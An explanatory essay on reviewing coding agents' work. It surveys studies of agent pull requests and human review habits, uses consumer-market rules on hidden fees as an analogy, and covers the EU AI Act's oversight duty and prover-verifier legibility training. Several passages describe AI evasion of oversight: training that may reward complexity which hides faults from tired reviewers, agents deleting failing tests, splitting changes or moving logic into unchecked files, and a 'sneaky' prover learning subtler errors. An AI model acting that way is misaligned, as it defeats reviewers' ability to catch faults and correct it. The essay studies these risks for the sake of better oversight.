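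A reviewer has to work out what a change is for, whether it does that, what else it might break, and whether the tests would catch a fault. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* suggests a ten-minute routine for reviewing agents' work. The reviewer first checks that the agent has not weakened the tests, for example by deleting one that failed. She then searches the project for existing code that does the same job as any new function, and traces the most important piece of logic from input to output. If the change affects logic significantly, she should also ask for a test that fails on the old code.

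This routine covers a single path through the code, and a 3,000-line change may contain dozens.

### New code that repeats old code

GitHub's advice to look for duplicates comes from a study of what agents add to a project. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) examined 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. The sample came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and by people.

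The agents' code looked similar to the people's on the usual measures. Agents added an average of 24 lines per file, compared with 23 for people. Cyclomatic complexity changed in about 15 percent of the files each group edited, and large increases were very rare, with five from agents and six from people.

The groups differed in redundancy. If a project already has a function that checks whether an email address is valid, an agent that doesn't look for it may write a second one with a different name and wording. If someone later fixes a mistake in the first function, the second will still contain it.

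To look for such copies, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, or vector, so that functions with similar purposes get similar vectors. They compared every new function f in a pull request with every function g already in the project, and kept the highest similarity they found:

redundancy = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g)).

Here v is a function's vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Excluding functions that were only moved or renamed, the average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

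This comparison covered 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. Because the score is the highest match, an author who adds more functions has more chances of a high score, even if they reuse code just as carefully. Agents' new functions in crewAI resembled existing ones more closely, but the comparison didn't measure how many of them were unnecessary.

The researchers also used a program to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's work were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers suggest that training on human approval has led agents to write code that looks right, which makes reviewers less vigilant. GitHub's guide goes further, stating that reviewers feel better about approving such code.

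The study measured the tone of comments, though, not how carefully anyone read the code or how often they approved it. Reviewers may see little point in getting angry with a machine. They also write different kinds of comments to agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, about 26 percent of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 2 percent of their comments on other people's work.

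*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests that the same maintainers had reviewed. Someone other than the pull request's author approved 35 percent of the agents' and 53 percent of the people's. In crewAI, the project in the redundancy study, reviewers wrote politely about agents' code but approved only 31 of 283 pull requests from agents (11 percent), compared with 205 of 284 from people (72 percent).

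### Size, acceptance and later repairs

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were smaller than people's, so agents do not always write larger changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a different sample of 37,623 pull requests from the same collection and found large differences between agents. The table also shows how often someone undid a merged change within 90 days.

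| Author | Median lines changed | Undone within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people in how often their work was later undone. Claude Code wrote the most deeply nested code, with the most branches per line, but projects kept its changes about as often as people's. These rates are approximate because Kraishan identified undone work by finding later changes to the same file with messages that mentioned undoing something, and some of those messages may have referred to other work.

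Reviewers do not seem to approve large changes automatically. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent studied. The median wait for a first human review was 12.6 hours for Claude Code's pull requests and between one and four hours for the other agents'. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared agent users by how active they had been on GitHub. The less active half sent pull requests that changed about 1.5 times as many files. Reviewers wrote 4.5 times as many comments on them and accepted them 31 percent less often. Size may not be the reason for these results, since large changes may also involve harder tasks and inexperienced users may give worse instructions.

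Simple acceptance rates can mislead too. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87 percent of pull requests from undisclosed agents and 79 percent of those from people. But within the same project, the undisclosed agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's. The agents' overall rate was higher because they had done more of their work in projects that accept nearly everything.

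Some faults get past review. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests for 30 days and looked for later ones that repaired them. They used an AI model to identify real repairs, and its classifications were correct in 90 percent of the cases they checked. Over the same months, 3.7 percent of agents' changes and 2.3 percent of people's needed a repair. Within the same project, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.10 to 2.39.

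The repaired changes had received slightly less review than the others. Among pull requests of similar size in the same project, those with ten times as many commits (saved steps in the work) before approval had about six times the odds of needing a repair afterwards.

The two studies of what happens to changes after merging rank the agents differently. Codex had the lowest share of changes undone but the highest share repaired, at 5.5 percent. Both studies cover agents from late 2024 to mid-2025, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

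### What developers read and what they skip

A project's records show who approved a change but not how closely they read it. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61 percent of agents' pull requests, but in projects that also had people's pull requests, the figure was 29 percent for agents and 35 percent for people. The study's counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the pull requests in each group.

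*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers review agents' work, based on interviews with 17 who regularly used coding agents in their jobs. Much of their effort came before the agent wrote anything, when they set limits on what it could do, split the job into small pieces and agreed a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning.

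The developers read more of the agents' code when more was at stake. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, said "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another let agents run freely on prototypes whose design didn't matter. When the developers asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

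The developers took several shortcuts in this work. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some skimmed the names of new functions, the agent's summary or a diagram they had asked it to draw. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

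They also treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, often when the agent had written the tests itself. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) shows that this is riskiest for edits that a task did not need. The researchers looked for such edits in thousands of changes that 18 models had made to real software, then planted small bugs in the changed code. The agents' own tests caught 73 percent of the bugs in code that the task needed, but only 31 percent of those in code that it didn't. Of the unneeded pieces that the researchers probed, 89 percent changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error.

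When reviewers use these shortcuts, an agent gains most from a sensible plan and passing tests, and the structure of its code matters less. Complex code could still help the agent indirectly if it made people give up on reading and rely on tests, as Wen and colleagues thought their reviewers had. The developers in the interviews instead said it was because they had not written the code and there was so much of it.

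The 17 people interviewed were experienced and described their own habits in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked for the same company as the researchers. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people review several days' worth of an agent's work.

### Weaker oversight without a motive

Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that such shortcuts will become more common whatever the agents are trying to do. The paper starts from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so she is least prepared to step in when it fails.

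Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone make review harder, because they produce plans, commands and code faster than anyone can read them. Suppose an engineer has two hours a day for reviews. If her colleagues send her three changes, she can spend 40 minutes on each. If they start using agents and send her twelve, she has ten minutes for each and will miss more faults, even if every change is as clear as before. After weeks of approving work that is nearly always fine, she also pays less attention and may lose some of the skill she needs to spot a fault.

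Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make things worse. A tired engineer approves work quickly if the explanation is fluent. If a developer counts her approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve, which they expect to be confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. On their account, an agent's work would come to look simpler, whereas the earlier models of confusion predict that it would get harder to follow. Both could happen in the same pull request if a short, reassuring description accompanies hard-to-follow code that nobody reads.

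Decades of research on automation support the argument about volume and fatigue. The training loop is a hypothesis that the paper does not test. One objection is that people will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions as they happen. That makes learning when to trust agents harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it.

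If volume is the cause, simpler code alone won't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, collected similar proposals from people who review agents' work, including limits on how many changes can wait for review.

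### Three explanations for code that is hard to review

An agent's code may be hard to review because the task requires complex code, because the agent was not trained to make code easy to maintain, or because training rewarded code whose problems reviewers missed. These explanations lead to different predictions, and only the last describes strategic complexity.

| Explanation | Different authors, same task | Right and wrong code from one model, same task | Less careful reviewers during training |
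|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs it | Equally complex | Equally complex | No effect |
| Training ignored maintainability | Agents' code more complex than it has to be | No particular pattern | No effect |
| Training rewarded what slips past review | Agents' code more complex than it has to be | Wrong code often more complex | More complex code |

*Benchmarking the Titans* (2026), one of several studies that compare code by different authors, gave several models the same programming tasks. The complexity scores of the models' code had correlations of 0.63 to 0.69. If each score were the task's difficulty plus something independent that the model added, the task would account for about two thirds of the variation. This could overstate the task's share, because models with similar training may add the same needless code in the same places. A correlation also wouldn't reveal a fixed amount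 of extra complexity that every model adds to every task.

Some of the complexity is avoidable. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) found that people's solutions generally had lower cyclomatic complexity than models' correct solutions, although people wrote longer functions. On harder tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote more complex solutions than its older GPT-4 models. The study of over-editing is further evidence, since by definition the task did not need the extra code.

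Training that ignores maintainability can explain that extra code, even with no reviewer involved. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of training methods, the usual reward for writing code from a description depends on whether the code works. A second email checker passes the same tests as the first, so such a reward doesn't train a model to look for the existing one. Other goals can also add complexity. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a project in which repeated security revisions produced overengineered programs.

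Studies disagree on whether incorrect code is longer than correct code. In *TensorBench* (2026), a set of tasks on a large software framework, failed attempts changed more lines than successful ones for every agent except Claude 4.6. With OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the median was 758 lines for failed attempts and 485 for successful ones. But in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), Huang, Mahmud and colleagues studied 65,663 short programs by 73 models and found that programs that passed their tests were longer on average than those that failed, perhaps because some of the failures were unfinished. The passing programs still scored better on maintainability.

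Neither result compares right and wrong answers to the same task, and a harder task could make an agent both write more and fail more often. The Codex agents made more than one and a half times as many edits when they failed as when they succeeded, which suggests that they kept revising code that didn't work. The dataset behind *Beyond Functional Correctness* would allow a better test, because it has ten answers from each model to each problem, of which the researchers used only the first.

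A clear gap would not prove that training had rewarded evasion, since a model that can't find the solution may add many special cases instead. The absence of a gap wouldn't rule it out either, because in the model of Asriyan and colleagues, designers of good products also make them complex when the overseer trusts them enough.

Maintainers of open-source projects merge large changes less often than small ones. This is evidence against the simplest account of how agents could evade review, in which large changes are approved because nobody can follow them. However, the merge rates combine good and faulty changes. An agent could still gain from complexity if it helped faulty changes more than it hurt sound ones, and none of these studies measured how complexity affects the approval of faulty changes alone.

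On present evidence, difficult tasks and rewards that ignore maintainability are enough to explain the code in these studies. Evasion remains a possible explanation, mainly because researchers have not tested its most distinctive prediction, which is that agents trained with less careful reviewers write more complex code. Most of the studies observe finished commercial agents, so they cannot vary the agents' training.

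Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer gets tired, which a company could do with its own records. Longer and denser work late in a session would be a warning sign. But the agent's performance may also decline as a session goes on, and one developer in the interviews said agents start doing random things after 30 minutes or an hour. A company could tell the two explanations apart by bringing in a fresh reviewer halfway through and seeing whether the agent's work became clearer again.

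## Disclosure and simplicity rules in consumer markets

A company that uses coding agents can set rules for how they present their work, such as a maximum length for each change. Governments have long made similar rules for sellers. Some of these rules require sellers to show the full price first, while others cap or ban a fee, help buyers compare offers, or standardise the product. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these rules, including whether sellers found another way to collect the money.

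### Showing the full price first

StubHub, a resale website for concert and sports tickets, charged buyers a fee of about 15 percent. From early 2014 it included this fee in every price it displayed. In August 2015 it went back to adding the fee at checkout, but only for a random half of its US visitors. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results for several million people.

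Both groups saw the full price before they paid, but the visitors who saw it only at checkout spent 21 percent more. They were 14 percent more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought paid almost 6 percent more per seat. When the fee appeared at the last step, only 19 percent of them completed their purchase, compared with 33 percent of the visitors who had known the full price all along. But so many more had reached that step that total sales still rose.

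Experience with the site helped buyers only a little. Hiding the fee until checkout raised spending by 15 percent among people who had visited at least ten times, compared with 22 percent among new visitors. Buyers who first saw the fee at checkout were also slightly less likely to leave StubHub over the following year, so the company had little reason to fear losing them. After the experiment, StubHub switched the whole site to showing the fee only at checkout. Sellers then began to list better seats, which buyers were now more willing to choose.

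Revealing fees late does not always increase sales. Blake and colleagues contrast their results with research by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues on more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which did not show its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started a purchase and more gave up, and the two effects cancelled out. StubHub's customers had many tickets to choose from, so starting again knowing the full prices took more work than it did for the cinema's customers.

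The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include all mandatory fees in any price they display since its rule on unfair or deceptive fees took effect on 12 May 2025. The rule does not ban or cap any fee. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of how well online shops serve AI buyers, notes that sellers may leave out government charges and shipping as long as they disclose them before the buyer agrees to pay. In 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on possible further rules for rental housing and for food and grocery delivery.

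California's law, SB 478, covers many more kinds of business and took effect in July 2024. The law "does not change what price a business can charge", according to the California Attorney General's guide, *SB 478*. Restaurants may still list a mandatory fee separately if they display it clearly.

A rule of this kind can make a difference even if nobody overlooks fees. *Nested search* (2026) models fully rational buyers who look at products in two stages. In this model, a ban on raising the price at the second stage lets firms commit to the first price, which buyers would otherwise have reason to doubt.

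### What happened to the other prices

Airbnb, the short-term rental website, began showing total prices at different times in different places. Guests in parts of Europe saw them from 2019. Skift (2024) reported that Californians would see them by default from July 2024, while other Americans had to turn them on. Almost 17 million guests had used the option by the time total prices became standard everywhere, according to Airbnb's *Total price display is now standard for guests worldwide*.

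In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues studied how hosts responded to the European change. Hosts who charged a cleaning fee cut it by 2 to 4 percent, while those who had never charged one raised their nightly price by 5 to 6 percent.

Comparing two listings helps explain the second result. If one flat costs €100 a night with no cleaning fee and another costs €80 a night plus €40 for cleaning, a two-night stay costs €200 in either. The old display made the first flat look €20 a night more expensive. Under the new one they look the same, so the first flat's host can charge more without losing guests. Guests who had always added up the totals may have lost a bargain, because hosts without cleaning fees no longer had to keep prices low to make up for looking expensive. According to a summary by UNLV, the university where one of the researchers works,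 higher nightly rates led to fewer bookings in some cases.

The change therefore made listings easier to compare, but it did not make all of them cheaper. The larger price change was among hosts who had hidden no fees, so looking only at the size of cleaning fees would have missed it.

### Capping a fee

Critics of fee limits compare them to Whac-A-Mole because a seller that loses one charge raises another, as the hotel in Gabaix and Laibson's model does. In the earlier example, it sold rooms for 82 and covered the loss by charging naive guests 30 for extras. If a law capped the price of extras at 10, sophisticated guests would no longer gain by avoiding them. The hotel would collect 10 from everyone and raise the room price to 90, which would fully offset the lost revenue.

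The cap still lowers a naive guest's total from 112 to 100 and raises a sophisticated guest's from 92 to 100. Guests no longer spend effort avoiding the extras, so the average guest is better off by 4.

Heidhues and colleagues' model gives a different result because the visible price can't fall far enough to return the hidden revenue to customers. In the earlier example, firms charged the lowest possible visible price, 90, plus a hidden 30 for a product that cost them 100. If a law capped the hidden charge at 15, competition would still push the visible price down to 90. Customers would pay 105 instead of 120, and the firms' profit per customer would fall from 20 to 5. Firms would raise the visible price to compensate only if the cap were below 10, because they would otherwise make a loss.

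US credit cards provide a test. The CARD Act of 2009 barred banks from charging customers a fee for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had opted in, and allowed only one such fee per billing cycle. Other limits, including on late fees, followed in 2010. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks issue in much the same way. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two kinds of card using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. Fees and interest on the two had moved together before the law, so the law probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

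The limits reduced annual fees by 1.6 percent of the average amount borrowed. Borrowers with poor credit scores saved the most, about $58 per account each year compared with about $8 for others. Savings across the country totalled $11.9 billion a year.

Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether banks had recovered the money in other ways. Their best estimate is that banks recovered almost none of it through higher interest charges, and they found no increase for new accounts either, where banks had more freedom to change the terms. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data rule out only a recovery of more than 61 percent. Even at that level, customers would have kept about $4.6 billion a year. Credit limits and borrowing did not change, but the study could not rule out a meaningful effect on the number of new accounts, and it covers only the first few years.

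Agarwal and colleagues explain that limiting a fee can lower the total cost to customers under two conditions. Competition must be weak enough that sellers have profit to lose, and customers must notice the fee so little that removing it would not make them willing to accept a higher price elsewhere. Where these conditions hold only partly, sellers may recover part of the money. They cite research by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who found that banks recovered about 30 percent of the revenue they lost to a later cap on the fees that shops' banks pay for debit-card transactions.

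Airline fares show displacement more clearly. EU law requires an advertised fare to include every unavoidable charge. In the early 2010s, several budget airlines responded by charging extra for the most common ways of paying. Ryanair charged £6 per passenger per flight to process a debit-card payment that cost it a few pence. The EU limited such surcharges to the seller's own costs from 2014 and later banned them for most cards. Some airlines also began to charge for ordinary hand luggage. A passenger can travel without a bag, so that charge counted as optional and did not have to be included in the advertised fare.

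### Helping buyers compare

The CARD Act was also meant to change customers' behaviour. It required each monthly statement to show how long the debt would take to clear if the customer made only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. The share of customers paying at the three-year rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about half a percent of what the fee limits saved them.

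The comparison is somewhat unfair to disclosure, because the message was about repaying debt, not fees. Many customers may also never have seen it, since some banks put it only in the statement, which online customers had to open separately.

A single score can be easier to use, but firms may learn to exploit how it is calculated. *Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) describes a case studied by Duarte and Hastings, in which the Mexican government combined the various fees on private pension accounts into one published index. Savers trusted the index and responded strongly to it, and firms shifted their charges to the fees that counted for less in it.

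This could leave savers worse off. Suppose an index gives one fee a weight of 80 percent and another 20 percent, while the typical saver is equally exposed to both. If a firm cuts the first fee by 1 point and raises the second by 3, the index falls by 0.2 points but the saver's average charge rises by 1 point, so she would have been safer ignoring the index.

Software can also compare offers. The assistants in the car-rental simulation saved their users money by reading every seller's terms. An AI buyer can also follow a strict rule that a person might not keep to, such as buying only if the total is certain to stay within a budget. Wording that suits a human customer may therefore be inadequate for her software. *Get In, Decide, Prove* notes that a page stating that tax will be added at checkout can comply with the US rule and still leave an AI buyer with this rule unable to tell whether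 the total is within budget.

### Why more capable buyers can lead to more obfuscation

Gu and Wenzel built a model to compare policies that make buyers harder to confuse with policies that raise the cost of confusing them. Two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each first decides how much to obfuscate and then sets a price. Confused buyers in Carlin's model choose at random, but buyers in this model never accept an offer they don't understand, so a firm that obfuscates loses customers.

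One of the two firms does it anyway. If both offers were clear, competition would drive prices down to cost. Once some buyers can't understand the first firm's offer, they can buy only from the second, which then has less reason to cut its price. The first firm ends up with fewer customers at a higher price. If the product is worth 1 to buyers and a share φ of them can't understand the first firm's offer, the second firm earns φ on average and the first earns

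φ(1 − φ) − the cost of obfuscating.

Buyers keep the rest of the product's value, (1 − φ)².

Suppose that each unit of obfuscation confuses another 10 percent of buyers and costs the firm 2.5 percent of the total value of purchases in the market. The firm does best with 3.75 units, which confuse 37.5 percent of buyers. The table applies Gu and Wenzel's formulas to education that halves the number of buyers each unit confuses and to regulation that doubles the cost of each unit.

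| | Units of obfuscation | Buyers confused | Value that buyers keep | Value spent on obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 3.75 | 37.5% | 39% | 9.4% |
| Buyers harder to confuse | 5 | 25% | 56% | 12.5% |
| Obfuscation more expensive | 2.5 | 25% | 56% | 12.5% |

Both policies help buyers equally here, but education makes the firm obfuscate more. When fewer buyers are confused, price competition increases, and the firm adds obfuscation to reduce it. If the firm had stayed at 3.75 units, education would have cut the share of confused buyers to 19 percent instead of 25. If a much stronger programme meant that each unit confused only 3 percent of buyers, the firm would choose 2.8 units, fewer than it did at the start.

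Education can also leave buyers worse off. If they feel protected and take less care, extra obfuscation may become more effective, and more of them may end up confused. Gu and Wenzel suggest that the Mexican index may have worked this way, though they know of no systematic evidence on how common such effects are in retail finance.

In the model, regulating firms reduces obfuscation whenever it makes further obfuscation more expensive. A rule that firms can easily get around achieves nothing. Either policy can also waste resources, and in the table the firm spends more on obfuscation after each policy. Other research that Gu and Wenzel discuss finds benefits in combining policies. Ko and Williams modelled price controls and compulsory disclosure of add-on charges, and found that either could do harm alone but not when used together.

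### Standardising the product

A government can go further and specify what counts as a simple product. Since 2019, EU law has let issuers label some securitisations, the kind of deal behind mortgage-backed securities, as "simple, transparent and standardised". To use the label, an issuer must pool loans of one type, such as mortgages or car loans. It may not include claims on other securitisations or trade the loans at its own discretion. Investors must get at least five years of data on how similar loans performed, and a model that calculates the payments they would receive under different conditions. Banks that buy labelled securities can hold less capital against them, which gives issuers a reason to qualify.

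These conditions address several problems in the mortgage deals that Ghent and colleagues studied. Investors with a payment model do not have to read hundreds of pages to work out how money flows to each layer. The ban on securitising other securitisations also excludes bundles of bundles, where Arora and colleagues showed that hidden bad loans can do the most damage.

The label indicates that an investor can analyse the deal, but a bank could still put poor loans into a simple structure. The same law therefore has a separate rule, with or without the label, against selecting loans for sale with the aim of making them perform worse than comparable loans the lender keeps. Like the lottery suggested by Arora and colleagues' model, this rule limits the seller's choice of what goes into the product instead of relying on buyers to discover what it chose.

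The label is optional, and issuers whose deals were already simple have the least to do to qualify, so comparing deals with and without it would not show how much it changes issuers' behaviour. The conditions also exclude some honest deals, such as those from a small lender that needs to combine different kinds of loan to make a pool large enough to sell. The label can't distinguish this necessary complexity from complexity that an issuer added to confuse investors.

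### Who chooses the format of an agent's work

StubHub tested two displays and kept the one that earned more. A developer could easily do the same with the screen on which people approve an agent's work, testing several designs and keeping the one with the highest approval rate. That screen might play down whatever makes reviewers hesitate, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A company that relies on the review has better reasons to choose a good format, because it is harmed by faults that get through.

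The format should also control when reviewers see each piece of information. StubHub's customers all saw the full price before they paid, but many had already settled on a ticket by then. An engineer who finds a serious limitation in the last line of a long summary may likewise have already decided to approve the change. A company could require its agents to put known limitations and untested cases first.

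Total prices work because mandatory charges are all amounts of money, so they add up to what the buyer will pay. A security risk and the difficulty of maintaining code have no common unit, so nobody can add them. A company can combine line counts, file counts and cyclomatic complexity into a score, but an agent trained to lower that score could do what the Mexican pension firms did and move the difficulty to whatever the score leaves out.

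Some facts about a code change can be itemised, much like a mandatory fee. A program can list every test the agent altered or deleted, every outside library it added and every file it touched. The list would not measure how hard the change is to understand, but the agent could not shorten it by rewording its summary, and the company would not have to rely on the agent to write it.

### Where complexity could move

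Limiting one kind of complexity may encourage another. If each change to a program were limited to 400 lines, an agent could split a 3,000-line change into eight changes of 375 lines. Each would be easier to read, but a reviewer might miss a fault that depends on how they fit together. The agent could also move some of the program's logic into configuration files that the limit doesn't cover, much as airlines moved charges from the fare to fees for hand luggage. Similarly, in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, penalising length in training made answers shorter but more overconfident.

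The CARD Act shows that displacement is not inevitable. Banks had made money from fees that many customers overlooked, and losing those fees did not force them to raise other charges. An agent that writes long code out of habit may likewise lose nothing by writing less, and so have no reason to add complexity elsewhere. Displacement is more likely if training has rewarded the agent for getting faults past reviewers, because a limit on length would leave that reward in place.

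A company could find out which of these is happening by copying the design of the credit-card study. It would apply the limit to some projects but not to similar ones, then compare review times, later repairs and other measures of complexity in both groups. Measuring only the length of changes could miss complexity added elsewhere, just as measuring only cleaning fees on Airbnb could miss increases in other charges.

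Giving reviewers better training or tools corresponds to Gu and Wenzel's policies for buyers, and changing an agent's reward corresponds to their policies for firms. Their reason for expecting more obfuscation depends on firms competing on price, so it does not carry over directly. For obfuscation to increase, the agent would also have to adapt to its reviewers. A finished model may keep writing the same way however skilled they become, although a later version trained on their decisions could change. The danger that protected people take less care applies more directly. An engineer with an automated checker may read less of the code herself, so a fault that the checker misses can get through more easily.

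### The EU's duty to make AI systems possible to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem more directly. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

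This duty does not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date is for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education and the administration of justice, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

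Even then, many agents will fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that marks exams would probably come under Article 14, while one that writes ordinary business software usually would not, even if its changes were very hard to review.

Article 14 mostly regulates the firm, in Gu and Wenzel's terms, because the provider has to make oversight possible. But it is more like a general duty to be clear than a rule about total prices, because it sets no format, no limit on complexity and no minimum share of faults that reviewers must catch. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing those standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

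A general duty has an advantage over a numerical limit because a provider can't satisfy it by moving complexity elsewhere, which would still leave people unable to oversee the system. However, the duty works only if someone measures how well people can oversee the system. Otherwise a provider might add a longer manual and a stop button and treat the duty as met. A stricter standard could require providers to give typical reviewers a realistic amount of time to check a sample of the system's work containing planted faults, and to report how many faults the reviewers caught.

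Even that test would suit some systems better than others. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes an AI system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once in use, and that its oversight rules are a poor fit for agents meant to work largely without people. A provider could test reviewers on an exam-marking system before selling it and expect similar results later. But an agent that chooses its own tools and can work for days may produce plans and code quite unlike anything in the test, so the provider would have to keep retesting reviewers on samples of the agent's recent work.

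## Training AI systems to produce checkable work

A developer can change the reward so that training favours work that people can check. A limit on the length of an agent's changes, by contrast, does not change what the agent learned in training.

### A penalty on complexity

The simplest way to do this is to subtract points for complexity. In the earlier example of training on approval, complex answers scored 0.2 points higher than plain ones, and their share rose from 50 to 88 percent at t = 10. If the developer takes 0.25 points off every complex answer, complex answers score 0.05 points lower than plain ones, and by the same reweighting formula their share falls from 50 to 38 percent.

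The penalty makes complexity rarer where it would have gained less than 0.25 points, but complexity that gains more still spreads. The penalty therefore works well against habits like needless jargon, which raters favour only slightly. It works less well against complexity that hides a serious fault, because getting the fault past a reviewer may gain much more than 0.25 points. A larger penalty would deter more of that, but it would also remove details that raters undervalue, such as a forty-line security check that few of them notice.

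The penalty also applies only to complexity the developer measures. Suppose that half of a model's answers are plain, 45 percent are long and confusing, and 5 percent are short but dense enough to be just as confusing. Both confusing kinds receive an extra 0.2 in reward, but the developer penalises only length.

| Kind of answer | Reward compared with a plain answer | Share at the start | Share at t = 10 |
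|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 50% | 44% |
| Long and confusing | −0.05 | 45% | 24% |
| Short and confusing | +0.2 | 5% | 32% |

The share of long answers almost halves, so a developer who tracked only length would think the penalty had worked. But the total share of confusing answers rises from 50 to 56 percent. To avoid this, the developer would have to reward something closer to the real aim of letting a checker tell good work from bad.

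### Provers and a weaker verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward checkable work directly. Their experiments at OpenAI used one model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems with known answers, and a much weaker model, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a prover on correctness alone, using a program that looked only at the final answer. The prover got much better at maths, but its solutions grew longer and began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower on these and made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from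 a less heavily trained prover. Their accuracy fell most on the problems that the prover often got wrong, where review is needed most.

No person or model read the solutions during this training, so they can't have become unreadable in order to get past a reader. The result shows that ignoring readability in training can be enough to make work hard to check. Wen and colleagues did not report how readable the code in their programming experiment became when the reward was true correctness, but in maths, at least, an accurate reward did not keep the work readable.

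The researchers define legibility, or how easily a less capable verifier can tell whether work is correct, through two requirements. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it. A verifier that simply accepted or rejected everything would fail one of these requirements. Real models can't meet either perfectly, so in practice the aim is for the verifier to accept most correct solutions and few deceptive ones.

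Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problems, much as a reward model learns from people's choices. The prover then trains against that verifier, with an instruction for each problem that assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including incorrect ones it scored highly, and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

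In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for other attempts at the same problem. A correct solution that scores 1.5 above average earns 1.5 in the helpful role and loses 1.5 in the sneaky role. Any solution scoring below average loses 1 in either role. A helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing.

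OpenAI's examples show how the sneaky solutions changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and done the rest of the arithmetic correctly, which made the father 75. A checker could find the first mistake by checking the arithmetic, but would have to go back to the question to find the later one.

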